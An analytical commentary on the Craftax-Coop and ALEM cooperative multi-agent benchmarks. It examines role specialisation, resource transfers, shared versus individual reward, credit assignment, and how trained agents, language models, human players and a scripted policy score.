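Tessera and colleagues counted the achievements that agents earned inside and outside their assigned roles, averaged over the three difficulty settings. The table gives their results for the trained agents and five of the 13 language models. The last column appears to be the share of achievements earned inside the role.

| Team | Inside role | Outside role | Share inside role |
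|---|---|---|---|
| Agents trained for one billion steps | 11.0 | 18.4 | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3 | 9.7 | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.8 | 5.5 | 59% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0 | 4.3 | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 4.7 | 5.1 | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3 | 2.1 | 36% |

If each achievement belongs to one role, the share earned inside the role would be 33% if all three agents earned every achievement the team reached, since one of the three is always the specialist, and 100% if only specialists earned them. The trained agents, at 38%, are close to the first case. For every achievement that a specialist earned, its two teammates earned about 1.7 outside their roles, out of a possible two, compared with 0.9 for Gemini and 0.7 for GPT-5.4.

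The trained agents thus behaved more like three generalists than a team of specialists. ALEM's reward scheme probably encouraged this. By default it rewards each agent for its own achievements, so a Miner that makes a stone sword earns a reward it would miss by leaving the job to the Warrior. The trained agents also had a billion steps in which to learn that repeated attempts are worthwhile, while the language models had no training in the game and could follow the role descriptions in their instructions.

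A high in-role share does not mean that a team played well. Gemma 4 31B stayed in role more often than Gemini but earned far fewer achievements of either kind. Gemma's smallest version still reached 56% while averaging only 1.7 achievements inside its role and 1.1 outside it. Tessera and colleagues swapped roles in a mixed team and found that which model holds which role can matter too.

Averaging over the difficulty settings hides how agents' behaviour changes with difficulty, which would be the most useful comparison here. Working outside a role takes a fraction of an extra step on Easy and about nine extra steps on Hard. Agents that take this into account should specialise more as α rises, while agents that ignore it would keep attempting the same actions and fail more often. Both would raise the share of successes inside the role, so a good test would also have to count failed attempts.

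## Requesting and giving resources

The roles in Craftax-Coop leave the Warrior without stone and the Miner without water, so teammates have to pass materials to each other. An agent uses a request action to ask its teammates for one type of resource, and a teammate uses a give action to hand over a unit of it. Al Omari and colleagues call this trading, but "transfer" is more exact because the giver gets nothing in return.

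### How a transfer works

Suppose the Warrior is thirsty and the Forager is standing beside a lake.

1. The Warrior spends one step on the action that requests water.
2. The game broadcasts the request to both teammates. They can see it for 10 steps.
3. Within those 10 steps, the Forager spends one step on the action "give to the Warrior".
4. Water moves from the Forager to the Warrior, however far apart they are.

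Al Omari and colleagues let agents transfer resources at any distance to encourage more transfers. Agents can transfer wood, stone, ores, food and water, but not anything they have made, such as pickaxes, swords, armour, torches or arrows.

ALEM has the same two kinds of action. According to the instructions that Tessera and colleagues give to language models, each gift moves one unit, and an agent can give only while a teammate has an open request. At the start of a game, an agent can request nine things: food, drink, wood, stone, coal, iron, diamond, ruby and sapphire. Saplings are not on this list, but one agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in its notes that it might ask a teammate for one.

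Requiring an open request causes problems when an agent cannot act. In ALEM, an agent whose energy reaches zero falls asleep until its energy is full. While asleep, it can send messages but cannot make a request. In one game, a Gemma Warrior with no food and three points of health could not move and messaged the Forager asking to be prioritised for food. Unless the Warrior had made a request in the previous ten steps, the Forager could not have fed it until it woke. Similarly, if the Miner dies carrying the team's iron, nobody can use that iron until a teammate revives the Miner.

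Keeping a team alive takes many transfers. Over 1,000 steps, the Miner and the Warrior together use 133 to 200 points of food and water. They start with 36 between them, so if each gift restores one point, the Forager has to make about 100 to 165 gifts to keep both from running out. Giving would take 10% to 16% of its actions, on top of the time it spends finding food and water.

Agents can give resources at any distance, but staying near a source can still help. The scripted team in ALEM waits beside a fountain on the dungeon floors so that the Forager can keep collecting water and passing it on while all three agents fight together.

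### Why agents cannot pass tools

Agents use up stone when they build or craft with it, but a pickaxe lasts. If the Miner could give the Warrior a stone pickaxe, the Warrior could mine its own stone, coal and iron for the rest of the episode. The Warrior would still need a partner under Zhang and Kambhampati's test, because only the Miner can make the pickaxe, but it would need the Miner's help only once.

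Because agents cannot give each other tools, a Warrior needs the Miner's help repeatedly. In ALEM's recipes, a stone sword takes one stone, an iron sword takes one each of stone, iron and coal, and iron armour takes three iron and three coal. A Warrior that wants all of these needs ten units of mined material, and without a pickaxe it has to get each one from the Miner. If the Miner could give it a pickaxe, the Warrior could mine all ten itself. The ban on passing tools also makes the team more vulnerable, since a Warrior with its own pickaxe could carry on mining after the Miner died.

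Other versions of the game let agents pass tools to each other. In the multi-agent Crafter tasks of *COOP²*, agents use a single "share" action to send a teammate resources or tools, choosing what to send and how much. These tasks make agents depend on each other differently, by requiring several of them to take part in collecting or crafting something. Every participant receives the item, so there is less need to pass it on afterwards.

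### The Warrior's stone sword

The stone sword is the simplest item in Craftax-Coop that the Warrior cannot make without the Miner's help. The table shows a team's progress from empty inventories to the finished sword, using quantities from ALEM's recipes.

| Step | Agent | Action | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Miner | Chops trees | Gains 3 wood |
| 2 | Miner | Places a crafting table | Uses 2 wood |
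| 3 | Miner | Makes a wooden pickaxe beside the table (**no Warrior can do this**) | Uses 1 wood |
| 4 | Miner | Mines a block of stone | Gains 1 stone |
| 5 | Warrior | Chops a tree | Gains 1 wood |
| 6 | Warrior | Requests stone | None |
| 7 | Miner | Gives to the Warrior within 10 steps | 1 stone moves from Miner to Warrior |
| 8 | Warrior | Makes a stone sword beside the table | Uses 1 wood and 1 stone |

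The Warrior could chop all the wood and place the table itself, but the rules stop it at the pickaxe, which it needs to mine. The Miner can do everything up to step 4 but cannot make the sword.

Apart from walking, the sequence takes ten actions, because the Miner has to chop three times. A lone player in ordinary Craftax needs eight, since it doesn't have to request or give. Cooperation therefore adds only two actions, but the agents have to get the timing right. The Miner needs at least six actions to get its first stone, plus the walk from the trees to the rock. If the Warrior requests stone as soon as the episode begins, the request will probably expire before the Miner has any.

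In Craftax-Coop, the Warrior can't tell when to ask for resources because it can't see its teammates' inventories and the game has no separate channel for messages. It can only repeat the request or learn roughly how long the Miner usually takes to collect them.

ALEM's agents can arrange a transfer in advance by message. At step 9 of one game, a Gemini Warrior planned to finish a joint task at a tree, move west at step 10, and give wood to the Forager at step 11. The plan assumed that the Forager would request the wood at step 10. The joint task was a handover task, which one agent starts and a different agent must finish within a set number of steps. Handover tasks involve no request, and neither agent has to give the other a resource.

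### The diamond sword

Al Omari and colleagues also give the example of a diamond sword, for which the Warrior has to request diamond from the Miner. The Miner has to make wooden, stone and iron pickaxes, in that order, before it can mine diamond.

By ALEM's quantities, the Miner has to chop five wood and mine three stone, one coal, one iron and two diamonds. It must also place a table and a furnace, make three pickaxes and give the Warrior both diamonds. That comes to 19 actions, not counting walking, compared with seven for the stone sword. The Warrior does almost the same as before, chopping one piece of wood, requesting diamond and making the sword.

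The diamond sword is thus much harder to get, mostly because of work that the Miner does alone, as it takes only one more gift between the agents. A team that makes stone swords but never a diamond one may have learned to share resources well enough and still be poor at finding ore or surviving underground.

ALEM also requires cooperation at the end of the chain, where the team has to build a special forge and two agents must craft the sword at it in the same step.

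### Gifts compared with markets

Agents in Craftax-Coop receive resources without giving anything in exchange, and the giver has no way to set terms. The Forager cannot demand stone in return for water. It can request stone separately, but the Miner may ignore the request no matter how much water it has received.

Prices would serve little purpose in Craftax-Coop because all three agents receive the same reward. If the Warrior paid the Miner for stone, the payment would only move resources within the team. Prices matter more when agents have separate interests, because a seller needs a reason to give up its goods. By default, ALEM rewards its agents individually, and none of its 93 achievements is for giving. A self-interested Miner would therefore have little reason to give away stone, except to keep a useful teammate alive or well armed.

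Earlier research platforms used real exchange. *Specialization and Exchange in Neural MMO* describes a system in which agents buy items their own profession cannot make, use them to produce better goods, and sell those goods on a global market. Other professions then use the goods to improve their own products. *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* describes a competition on the same platform, in which 128 agents in 16 teams had to make decisions about trade as well as foraging, combat and specialisation. A sale in this competition might help a rival team, a risk that a Craftax-Coop team never faces.

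Neural MMO's designers built a market into the game, whereas *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) studied whether agents could learn to barter and arrive at prices themselves. Each agent was permanently either an apple farmer or a banana farmer, and could grow fruit, eat it for reward and offer to exchange it with others. The game had no correct price, because an agent's best offer depended on what the other agents were doing.

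The agents learned to trade fruit. When the researchers changed the supply of a fruit or the demand for it, production, consumption and prices moved in the directions that economic theory predicts. On maps where apples and bananas were plentiful in different regions, each region developed its own prices. Some agents then learned to carry fruit between regions, buying where it was cheap and selling where it was expensive, and they earned more than they would have by growing and selling fruit.

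Johanson and colleagues point out that textbook economics assumes the ability to trade. A farmer with corn who wants chickens must know that another farmer has chickens and wants corn, and that some series of actions will exchange them. Agents that learn from reward start without this knowledge. Craftax-Coop makes part of the problem easier because a request shows what a teammate wants and the give action transfers the resource in one step. The agents still have to learn who is likely to have the resource and when it is worth asking.

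A barter is also better evidence of mutual benefit than a gift is. A farmer in the fruit game could eat its own crop, so it didn't need to accept a bad offer. It might still make mistakes, but it would learn from its reward to avoid exchanges that left it worse off. A Miner in Craftax-Coop may give the Warrior stone that the Miner needed more, and an observer couldn't tell from the transfer that this was a mistake.

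### Trading by trained teams

Al Omari and colleagues counted trades in Craftax-Coop for three learning algorithms, each trained for a billion steps with three seeds. Teams traded most under MAPPO, then IPPO, then PQN. The Warrior made stone swords mainly under MAPPO, less often under IPPO and never under PQN.

The swords are stronger evidence of cooperation than the trade counts, because a Warrior can make one only if the Miner has mined stone, the Warrior has asked for it and the Miner has answered in time. Al Omari and colleagues conclude that MAPPO's agents learned to share resources meaningfully and that the algorithms differ in their ability to cooperate. This is a fair conclusion for stone, but a sword needs only one stone. A team could make a sword in every episode and still share food and water badly.

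MAPPO may have an advantage because one of its networks receives the whole team's observations during training, so that network can learn that the Warrior's request combined with the Miner's stone is promising. PQN may have done badly because it explores by usually picking the action it rates highest and occasionally picking one at random. Johanson and colleagues note that, with this kind of exploration, the probability of finding a new sequence of actions by chance falls exponentially with the length of the sequence.

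The settings that Tessera and colleagues used for the same algorithm in ALEM give a sense of scale. The share of random actions starts at 100% and falls to 1%. With 60 actions to choose from, an agent that has settled at 1% picks any particular action it does not favour about once in 6,000 steps. The chance that the Warrior randomly requests stone at a given step, and that the Miner then randomly gives it within ten steps, is about

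(1 / 6,000) × (10 / 6,000) = 1 / 3,600,000.

Even then, the Miner must already have stone, and the Warrior must then make the sword before either agent earns the reward. Random actions are much more common early in training, but the Miner rarely has stone to give then. These figures are only a rough guide to Craftax-Coop, where the settings may have differed, but they suggest how an algorithm could train for a billion steps without learning to make the sword.

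In a game that Al Omari and colleagues designed to require trading, MAPPO's teams traded most and made the most swords but had the lowest final return of the three. The returns were close, however, and the stone sword is a small part of the 581-point maximum. Each transfer also takes up actions that the agents could have used to gather or explore.

### Why the number of trades says little

The language models in ALEM show a similar mismatch. Tessera and colleagues counted an average of 48.9 trades per evaluation for GPT-5.4, the most of any model, and 29.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet Gemini's share of the reward for joint tasks was 2.5 to 6 times as large as GPT-5.4's, depending on the difficulty setting. They think this suggests that local acts of cooperation do not necessarily lead to sustained coordination.

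The two measures differ partly because agents can strike a monster or mine a rock together without giving each other anything. GPT-5.4 could therefore give its teammates many resources and still do badly at coordinating its actions with theirs. Its trades may also have helped with ordinary achievements, where it ranked second among the language models, behind Gemini.

The number of trades also depends on how long a team survives. Gemini's ten games on Hard lasted about 1,140 steps on average and Gemma 4 31B's twenty games about 410, so Gemini had far more time to trade. A rate per 1,000 steps would be a fairer comparison. If Gemini's games were about as long on the other settings, its teams made roughly one transfer every 39 steps. That rate is much too low for the Forager to have fed both teammates throughout, so the teammates probably found much of their own food and water, as ALEM's soft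 roles allow.

Transfers also differ in how much they are needed. ALEM's forge takes ten stone, three iron and two coal. If three agents each held five of these 15 units, they would need ten transfers to gather them in one inventory. Ten transfers might instead keep a thirsty teammate alive for 200 to 300 steps, or move wood to an agent standing next to a tree. Two agents could also pass the same piece of wood back and forth ten times, a kind of loop that Biswas and colleagues left out of their Overcooked counts.

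Fewer trades can even be a sign of good judgement. On Easy, for example, a Warrior beside a lake gains nothing by asking for water. A team that requests only resources that are far away or hard to obtain would make fewer trades and waste less time.

The count also leaves out requests that nobody answered. Suppose one team makes 50 requests and answers 45, while another makes 500 and answers 50. The second team makes more trades but leaves 90% of requests unanswered. The share of requests that teammates answer would be more informative, if it excluded requests that nobody could have met. Researchers could also track each unit after the transfer to see whether the recipient ate it, crafted with it or was still carrying it when the episode ended.

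Johanson and colleagues' experiments suggest another test, which is to change how scarce a resource is and see whether the agents respond. If agents give water because they have learned that teammates need it, the Forager should collect and hand over more when the others lose water faster. Agents that trade out of habit would behave much as before.

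## Shared achievements, reward and credit

Neither Craftax-Coop nor ALEM directly rewards an agent for giving stone to a teammate. The benefit comes later, if the Warrior uses the stone to make a sword and earns an achievement. Three rules determine how much the sword is worth and to whom: which agents can earn the achievement, which agents receive the reward for it, and how much it adds to the team's score. The table compares these rules for stone swords, which belong to the Warrior's role, and wooden swords, which any agent can make.

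| | Craftax-Coop | ALEM |
|---|---|---|
| Who can make a stone sword | Only the Warrior | Any agent, though non-specialists often fail |
| Who receives the reward for it | All three agents | The agent that made it |
| How often stone swords can count in the score | Once | Once |
| How often wooden swords can count in the score | Up to three times, once per agent | Once |

### Who receives the reward

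The reward schemes of both benchmarks derive from Craftax, in which an achievement earns 1, 3, 5 or 8 points depending on its difficulty. Matthews and colleagues first gave one point for every achievement, but their agents usually died soon after entering the dungeon and learned to stay out of it, so they made the harder achievements worth more. A player also loses 0.1 for every point of damage and gains 0.1 for every point of health it recovers. Over an episode, these rewards add up to a tenth of the difference between final and starting health, or −0.9 for a player that starts with nine health points and dies. They give early feedback about danger but barely change the total reward.

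In Craftax-Coop, every agent receives the reward for whatever any agent achieves. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards that the Miner, the Forager and the Warrior earn through their own actions at a given step, each of the three agents receives

R = r₁ + r₂ + r₃

An achievement rewards the whole team the first time each agent reaches it, so if all three agents make a wooden sword, the team is rewarded three times. In ALEM, the Miner receives only r₁ by default. Only agents that took part in a joint task receive the bonus for completing it.

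### A Miner's reasons to give stone

Suppose the Miner has a spare stone, the Warrior has requested it, and a stone sword is worth one point. In Craftax-Coop, the Miner spends one step giving the stone away and receives the point when the Warrior makes the sword. Keeping the stone would be better only if the Miner could soon use it to earn more than one point another way. This incentive disappears after the first sword, since a second one earns nothing. Further gifts of stone have to lead to reward in some other way, for example by going into an iron sword.

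In ALEM, the Miner gives up a step and a stone to make the same gift, and only the Warrior gets the point. The Miner can still gain indirectly. The ladder to the next floor works only after the team has killed enough monsters on the current one, and when one agent climbs down, the game moves all three. A better-armed Warrior can therefore get the Miner to the next floor and its rewards sooner. The Miner also needs a living partner for many joint tasks, which reward everyone who takes part. But these gains come much later than the sword and depend on many other events, so a learning algorithm will have difficulty linking them to the gift.

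ALEM's soft roles weaken the incentive further. The Miner can use the stone to attempt its own sword, with a 70% chance of success on Easy, and gets the point if it succeeds. If the Warrior then makes one too, both agents receive reward in training, but the team's reported score rises only once because it excludes duplicate achievements.

Neither scheme affects the language models, because they do not learn from reward while playing. Tessera and colleagues tell each model that it is in a "3-agent cooperative survival game" and should maximise the number of achievements, but do not specify whether this means its own achievements or the team's. If a language model playing the Miner gives stone away, it does so because of these instructions and how it learned to respond to requests.

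### Role limits and the 581-point maximum

Al Omari and colleagues report Craftax-Coop scores as a share of the 581-point team maximum, which is 97 points below what three agents could earn in Craftax-MA. Role limits probably account for most of this difference but cannot account for all of it.

When only one role can earn an achievement, the maximum falls by twice the achievement's value, because two teammates can no longer earn it. For example, reserving a one-point pickaxe for the Miner removes two points. The total reduction from such limits must therefore be even, but 97 is odd, so some other change to the achievements or their values must have contributed.

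ALEM, which builds on Craftax-Coop, suggests a possible explanation. Its ordinary achievements are worth 217 points, nine fewer than those in Craftax. If Craftax-Coop already used the same values, three agents without roles could earn 3 × 217 = 651 points. This is 70 more than 581, and the maximum would fall by 70 if achievements worth 35 points in total were each open to only one role. This explanation is inferred from the totals, but it is plausible because the rules reserve about 20 achievements for a single role, such as those for pickaxes, torches, bows, better swords and several kinds of food, and many of them come early in the game.

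Craftax-Coop requires agents to specialise for some achievements but rewards duplicated work on the rest. A team reaches the 581-point maximum only if every agent completes every achievement its role allows. If all three agents make a wooden sword, the team earns three times as much for it as it would if one agent made a sword and the others did something more useful.

### ALEM's base, coordination and total scores

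In ALEM, an achievement adds to the score once per episode if any agent reaches it. Tessera and colleagues divide the 93 achievements into 66 ordinary ones, worth 217 points, and 27 that involve joint action, worth 159. They report three percentages:

- The base score is the team's points from ordinary achievements, divided by 217.
- The coordination score is its points from joint achievements, divided by 159.
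- The total score is all its points, divided by 376.

On Hard, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a base score of 13.8% and a coordination score of 17.5%. Its total follows from these two figures:

0.138 × 217 = 29.95 points

0.175 × 159 = 27.83 points

(29.95 + 27.83) / 376 = 15.4%

The total is a weighted average of the base score (about 58%) and the coordination score (about 42%). A team that earned the same 57.8 points from ordinary achievements alone would also have a total of 15.4%, but its base score would be 26.6% and its coordination score would be zero. The total therefore does not show how much joint work a team did.

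Joint achievements are worth 5.9 points each on average, compared with 3.3 for ordinary ones. Judging by their names, one action may complete several of them. If two agents mine a block of stone that requires both, they may earn one achievement for a two-agent task and another for mining stone together, but repeating the task earns nothing more. The coordination score counts the different joint tasks a team has completed at least once, so a team that succeeds by luck on its only attempt scores as much as one that succeeds every time.

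Base and joint achievements also overlap in the skills they require. Making a diamond pickaxe, sword or piece of armour counts towards the base score but takes at least two agents at ALEM's special forge. Nine of the 27 joint achievements involve diamonds, rubies or sapphires, so a team that is bad at mining will never reach them, however well its agents work together.

Benchmark designers can put much more weight on joint work. In *COOP²*, Yang and colleagues assign 1 point to wood, 10 to stone, 25 each to coal and iron, and 80 to diamond. Collecting coal takes two agents, and collecting iron or diamond takes three. A team that collected one of each would earn 130 of its 141 points (92%) from joint work.

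### Credit across agents and over time

To learn from a reward, an agent has to work out which earlier actions led to it. Shared reward adds noise, which Al Omari and colleagues suspected was why larger teams did worse in Craftax-MA. If the three agents' rewards vary independently and by similar amounts, the variance of their sum is three times that of one agent's own reward, so an agent would need roughly three times as much experience to measure the effect of its own actions equally well.

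Death adds more noise to the learning signal. Craftax-Coop ignores a dead agent's actions, but the agent still shares in its teammates' rewards. Unless the learning algorithm leaves out the steps when the agent is dead, it may reinforce or discourage actions that had no effect.

Individual reward removes most of this noise, but it also removes the Miner's direct reward for helping the Warrior. Shared reward creates a reason to give but makes that reason harder for agents to detect. MAPPO's central network can reduce the noise. If the network already predicts the reward for the Warrior's sword, that reward causes little change in the behaviour of a Miner that happened to be walking past.

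Delay is a separate difficulty, since thirst begins to damage an agent's health only when its water runs out, 180 to 270 steps after the start if it never drinks. Learning algorithms usually give less weight to later rewards. In ALEM's training settings, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, so a loss of 0.1 for damage counts for

0.1 × 0.99¹⁸⁰ = 0.016 after 180 steps, and

0.1 × 0.99²⁷⁰ = 0.007 after 270 steps.

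Death reduces an agent's total reward far more than one point of damage does, because a dead agent can't earn anything else unless a teammate revives it. But the agent still has to connect that loss to its failure to drink hundreds of steps earlier. With the same settings, PPO multiplies the direct effect of a surprising result by about 0.79 for each step back in time, leaving less than 1% after 20 steps. For longer gaps, PPO depends on the network that predicts future reward, which must have learned that a thirsty agent is likely to do badly.

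In Craftax-Coop, the link between water and health also involves two agents. The Forager has to collect water and give it away, and the benefit appears much later in a teammate's health. The Miner has to learn that requesting water prevents damage long afterwards, although most of its early requests probably went unanswered.

### Three algorithms with similar returns

In the billion-step Craftax-Coop runs, teams trained with MAPPO traded the most and learned fastest at first. But they finished with the lowest return (the total reward in an episode), though not far below the teams trained with IPPO and PQN.

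Al Omari and colleagues note that independent learning (IPPO) sometimes did better than MAPPO in their experiments, even though MAPPO uses the whole team's observations in training. They conclude that the multi-agent adaptation of PPO is overfitted to a small number of popular test games.

The comparison between MAPPO and IPPO is too rough to support this conclusion. The researchers ran fewer copies of the game at once under MAPPO because it needed more memory, so the central network was not the only difference between the two. The settings for both came from single-agent Craftax and had not been tuned for teams. With only three seeds, a small difference in final return could also be due to chance.

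The similarity of the returns is more informative than their order. MAPPO, IPPO and PQN handle information about teammates very differently, so their returns would probably have differed more if handling that information were the main obstacle. The similar returns are easier to explain if all three kinds of team ran into an obstacle that none of the algorithms addresses, such as starvation on the surface or early death underground.

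### An immediate reward for food and water

Al Omari and colleagues suspected that so many trained agents died of thirst and hunger because the benefits of drinking were delayed. To test this, they ran MAPPO again with a changed reward, in which a team gained 0.1 for every unit of food or water an agent gained and lost 0.1 for every unit an agent lost. They repeated the experiment with three seeds, and returns rose by what they call a noticeable margin.

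Most of this rise must have come from achievements, because the extra reward adds little over an episode. Its gains and losses cancel out, leaving a tenth of the difference between an agent's final and starting supplies. An agent that starts with nine units each of food and water and ends with none loses 1.8 points overall. Agents cannot build up a large surplus because their storage is limited. Al Omari and colleagues point out that this limit also stops agents from exploiting the reward by eating and drinking endlessly.

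The experiment is good evidence that delay was holding the teams back, because the rules of the game stayed the same. A drink now earned 0.1 immediately. It might also prevent damage, and the 0.1 penalty for it, 180 to 270 steps later, but at ALEM's discount rate the immediate reward has 6 to 15 times the weight of that penalty.

The rise in return is weaker evidence about sharing. If the Forager gives the Miner one unit of water, the Forager's supply falls by one and the Miner's rises by one, so the new reward is −0.1 + 0.1 = 0. Because the agents share all reward, neither gains immediately from the gift. The agents get the new reward for collecting food and water, but only while the Forager has room to store more. A Forager with a full store can give water away and then drink again for another 0.1, so it has some indirect incentive to share.

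At least two changes could explain a higher return. The Forager might have learned to survive and keep earning achievements after its teammates had starved, since an episode continues as long as one agent lives. Or it might have collected and shared more water, so that all three agents lived longer. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to compare how long the Miner and the Warrior survived, and how much food and water they received, with and without the extra reward.

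### Five billion training steps

Al Omari and colleagues also trained MAPPO for five billion steps, again with three seeds, to test whether one billion was too few for a game this large. The return levelled off at around one billion steps, and the remaining four billion added only 2% of the total reward, which is about 12 points when measured against the 581-point maximum, or four per agent. At the end of training, teams reached the gnomish mines, the third of the nine levels, in less than 2% of episodes.

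Al Omari and colleagues attribute the plateau to poor exploration. As with a single Craftax agent, a team that almost never reaches the mines gets almost no practice there, so more training mostly adds experience of the upper two levels. The same problem occurs within a level when an achievement requires a long series of actions that a team rarely completes by chance.

A lone agent reaches a similar plateau. Matthews and colleagues trained a single player for ten billion steps, and it did not get into the gnomish mines either. They also tried three methods that give an agent extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, a common remedy for poor exploration. None improved the return in a billion steps of training, and one lowered it considerably. These players had no teammates to feed or wait for, so a team can get stuck at this point even if its members cooperate.

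Part of the small gain over the last four billion steps may also come from the training schedule. Matthews and colleagues noticed that their agent's reward rose faster towards the end of training, and that this happened at about the same level of reward in runs of one billion and ten billion steps. They attribute this to a schedule that makes each update smaller as training goes on. Al Omari and colleagues used the same settings for PPO, so smaller updates may have helped their teams gain a little at the end without discovering anything new.

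The need to cooperate could still make exploration harder in Craftax-Coop. The gnomish mines are dark, so a team whose Miner has died of thirst has nobody to place torches and is unlikely to get far there, even if the Warrior fights well. That team explores poorly because it failed to supply water, but its low return looks the same as that of a team that never found the ladder.

### Telling poor cooperation from poor survival

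A Miner can die of thirst for several reasons. The Forager may never have found a lake, or a zombie may have killed the Forager on the way. The Miner may not have requested water, or the Forager may have had water and seen the request but done something else. The last two are failures of cooperation, whereas a Forager could also fail to find a lake in a game without teammates. All four leave the team with fewer achievements and a lower return.

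High returns do not always indicate cooperation either. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) reports that a trained team earned high reward in one Overcooked kitchen even though one agent waited about 72% of the time and neither agent handed anything to the other.

Two modified versions of Craftax-Coop would help identify the cause of the low returns. The first would remove hunger and thirst, which would show how much of the problem comes from the need for food and water. The second would keep both, but the game would automatically fulfil every request for food or water whenever the Forager had some to spare. If automatic giving raised the return almost as much as removing hunger and thirst, the main problem would be the Forager's failure to give. If it made little difference, the Forager was probably collecting too little or its teammates were not asking. Researchers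 would have to train new teams in each version, since agents that had learned to expect no answer might never make a request.

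## How trained agents, language models and people score

Tessera and colleagues tested 13 language models in ALEM. Each team was made up of three copies of one model, one in each role. Two of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, are commercial and ran at a high reasoning setting. The other 11 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: six from Alibaba's Qwen family, three versions of Google's Gemma 4 and two of Meta's Llama models. The commercial models played ten games at each difficulty setting and the open-weight models played 20. None had been trained by playing in ALEM, though the text they were trained on may have included the rules of Craftax.

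### What each model sees, remembers and sends

At each step, a model receives instructions, its last eight observations and actions, and a text description of the current scene. The instructions cover its role, the crafting recipes, how to survive and how joint tasks work, but omit details of the deeper floors until the team reaches them. The scene description lists the agent's coordinates, the nearby terrain and creatures, its inventory, its teammates' positions and health, and the actions it can take.

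The description also includes any joint tasks in view. At the start of one game, the Forager could read that a tree four steps away needed three agents at once and that the building site in front of it needed two. It could also read which side of the tree and the site it was on. A model therefore doesn't have to discover that a task needs partners, but it does have to get them to the right places at the right time.

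The model replies with one action. It can add a message of up to 400 characters to both teammates and up to 1,000 characters of private notes. It does not keep its reasoning from earlier steps, and it loses anything that happened more than eight steps ago unless it is in the notes. The whole reply, including the reasoning, can be up to 8,192 tokens (word fragments).

If a reply contains no valid action, the game prompts the model again, and after repeated failures the agent does nothing for that step. Eleven of the models gave a readable action more than 98% of the time. Qwen3.6 35B did so 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the difficulty setting, and Gemma 4 26B 61% to 64%, so both models' scores partly reflect trouble with the answer format.

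### Total scores

The 13 models averaged about 6% of the total reward, or roughly 23 of the 376 points. Most got no further than the basic achievements. Gemini did best by a wide margin.

| Team on Hard | Games | Average steps per game | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 1 | 455 | 22.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 1,136 | 15.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 412 | 7.9% |
| All 13 language models | 10 or 20 each | Varies | About 6% |

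Agents that had trained for a billion steps scored somewhat higher than Gemini on Hard. Gemini came close to them without any practice.

The language models' average score was almost the same on Easy, Medium and Hard, although joint tasks become much harder as the difficulty increases. Tessera and colleagues suggest that most models complete too few joint tasks for the difficulty to affect their scores. The trained agents and Gemini complete more joint tasks, and their scores fell as the difficulty increased.

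Larger models did not reliably score higher. Llama 3.3 70B averaged about two achievements linked to a role, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B averaged 3.4. Longer games did not always bring higher scores either, because a team can stay alive for hundreds of steps without making anything new.

### Why the human score is not directly comparable

The three people co-wrote the ALEM paper. They played one game on Easy and one on Hard. The 22.1% comes from the Hard game, which they stopped after 455 of a possible 10,000 steps. All three were still alive and had reached the second floor, so they would probably have scored more if they had continued. The language models played until everyone had died or the steps ran out.

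Several other differences favoured the people. They knew the game well, although they had no practice round. They took turns at one keyboard, and the screen showed the view of whoever was choosing, so each player could see what the others saw, and the last to choose could know what the other two had just picked. This makes it much easier to act together in the same step. The people could also talk as much as they liked. The language models choose at the same time, each from its own view, and can send only one short message per step.

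The people also played both games in the same world. The difficulty setting doesn't change the map, so if they played Easy first, they already knew where to find things when they started on Hard. Their Easy game ended with all three dead after 478 steps, also on the second floor. Hard is unlikely to be the safer setting, so they probably did better on it because of luck or what they learned in the other game.

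A fairer comparison would use Gemini's score in that same world after 455 steps. Still, the people earned about 83 points in 455 steps, while Gemini's teams averaged 58 in more than twice as many. Experienced players who can see each other's screens can evidently do better than the best language model tested. The experiment didn't test how three strangers at separate computers would do, and full-length games would be hard to arrange. If the players used all of the Hard game's two-hour limit, 10,000 steps at the same pace would take about 44 hours.

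### The trained agents

Tessera and colleagues trained agents with four algorithms. Three are IPPO, MAPPO and PQN with value decomposition, the same kinds that Al Omari and colleagues used in Craftax-Coop. The fourth, HyperMARL, adds a network that generates different policy weights for each agent, which makes it easier for teammates to learn different behaviour. They trained agents with each algorithm at each difficulty setting, separately for 100 million and one billion steps, using five seeds each time. alem-world published all 120 resulting sets of policies in *Alem RL Baselines*.

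These agents receive the scene as an array of numbers and have no written instructions. They can broadcast signals on four channels, but the signals have no meaning until the agents learn to use them. They also practice for a billion steps, while Gemini played only about 11,360 steps on Hard in total. The two kinds of agent therefore reach similar scores with very different inputs and amounts of preparation.

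To test whether more training would solve the game, the researchers trained HyperMARL on Hard for three billion steps. Its base score levelled off early, but its coordination score was still rising at the end. In Craftax-Coop, by contrast, the return barely grew after the first billion steps. Joint tasks in ALEM appear on the surface from the start of every episode, so agents can keep practising them even if they never reach a new floor. Total reward was still far below the maximum when training ended.

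### The scripted policy

No team came near 100%, possibly because much of the maximum score is out of reach for anyone. Tessera and colleagues wrote the scripted policy to find out how much of that score a well-informed player can earn. The program has access to the whole map, the health and position of every creature, the requirements of every joint task and the effect of each potion. It also controls all three agents, so it doesn't need to send messages or predict what a teammate will do.

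The program still has to obey the rules of the game, so its agents get hungry, need the right tools and often fail at actions outside their roles. Before each move, it simulates one step ahead, and if anyone would be hurt or killed, it tries alternatives such as attacking, dodging or standing still. It attempts a joint task only if enough agents can fit around the target.

The designers set the program's priorities by watching how it did in the evaluation worlds, an advantage that the trained agents and language models did not have. Any points the program earns are attainable, at least by a player with full information. Its score may not be the highest possible, since its priorities are handwritten and it looks only one step ahead.

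### Why GPT-5.4 scored far below Gemini on joint tasks

Gemini's coordination score on Hard was 17.5%. Across the difficulty settings, its score was 2.5 to 6 times GPT-5.4's, so GPT-5.4 must have scored between about 3% and 7% on Hard. Gemma 4 31B scored higher, at 8.8%, although GPT-5.4 did better than Gemma on ordinary achievements.

Tessera and colleagues conclude that skill at individual tasks does not imply skill at coordination. Qwen3.5 122B and Gemma 4 26B showed the opposite pattern, with higher coordination scores than base scores, which supports this conclusion. A model can therefore be weak at the ordinary game and still take some of the opportunities for joint work. Gemma 4 26B did this even though it failed to give a readable action more than a third of the time.

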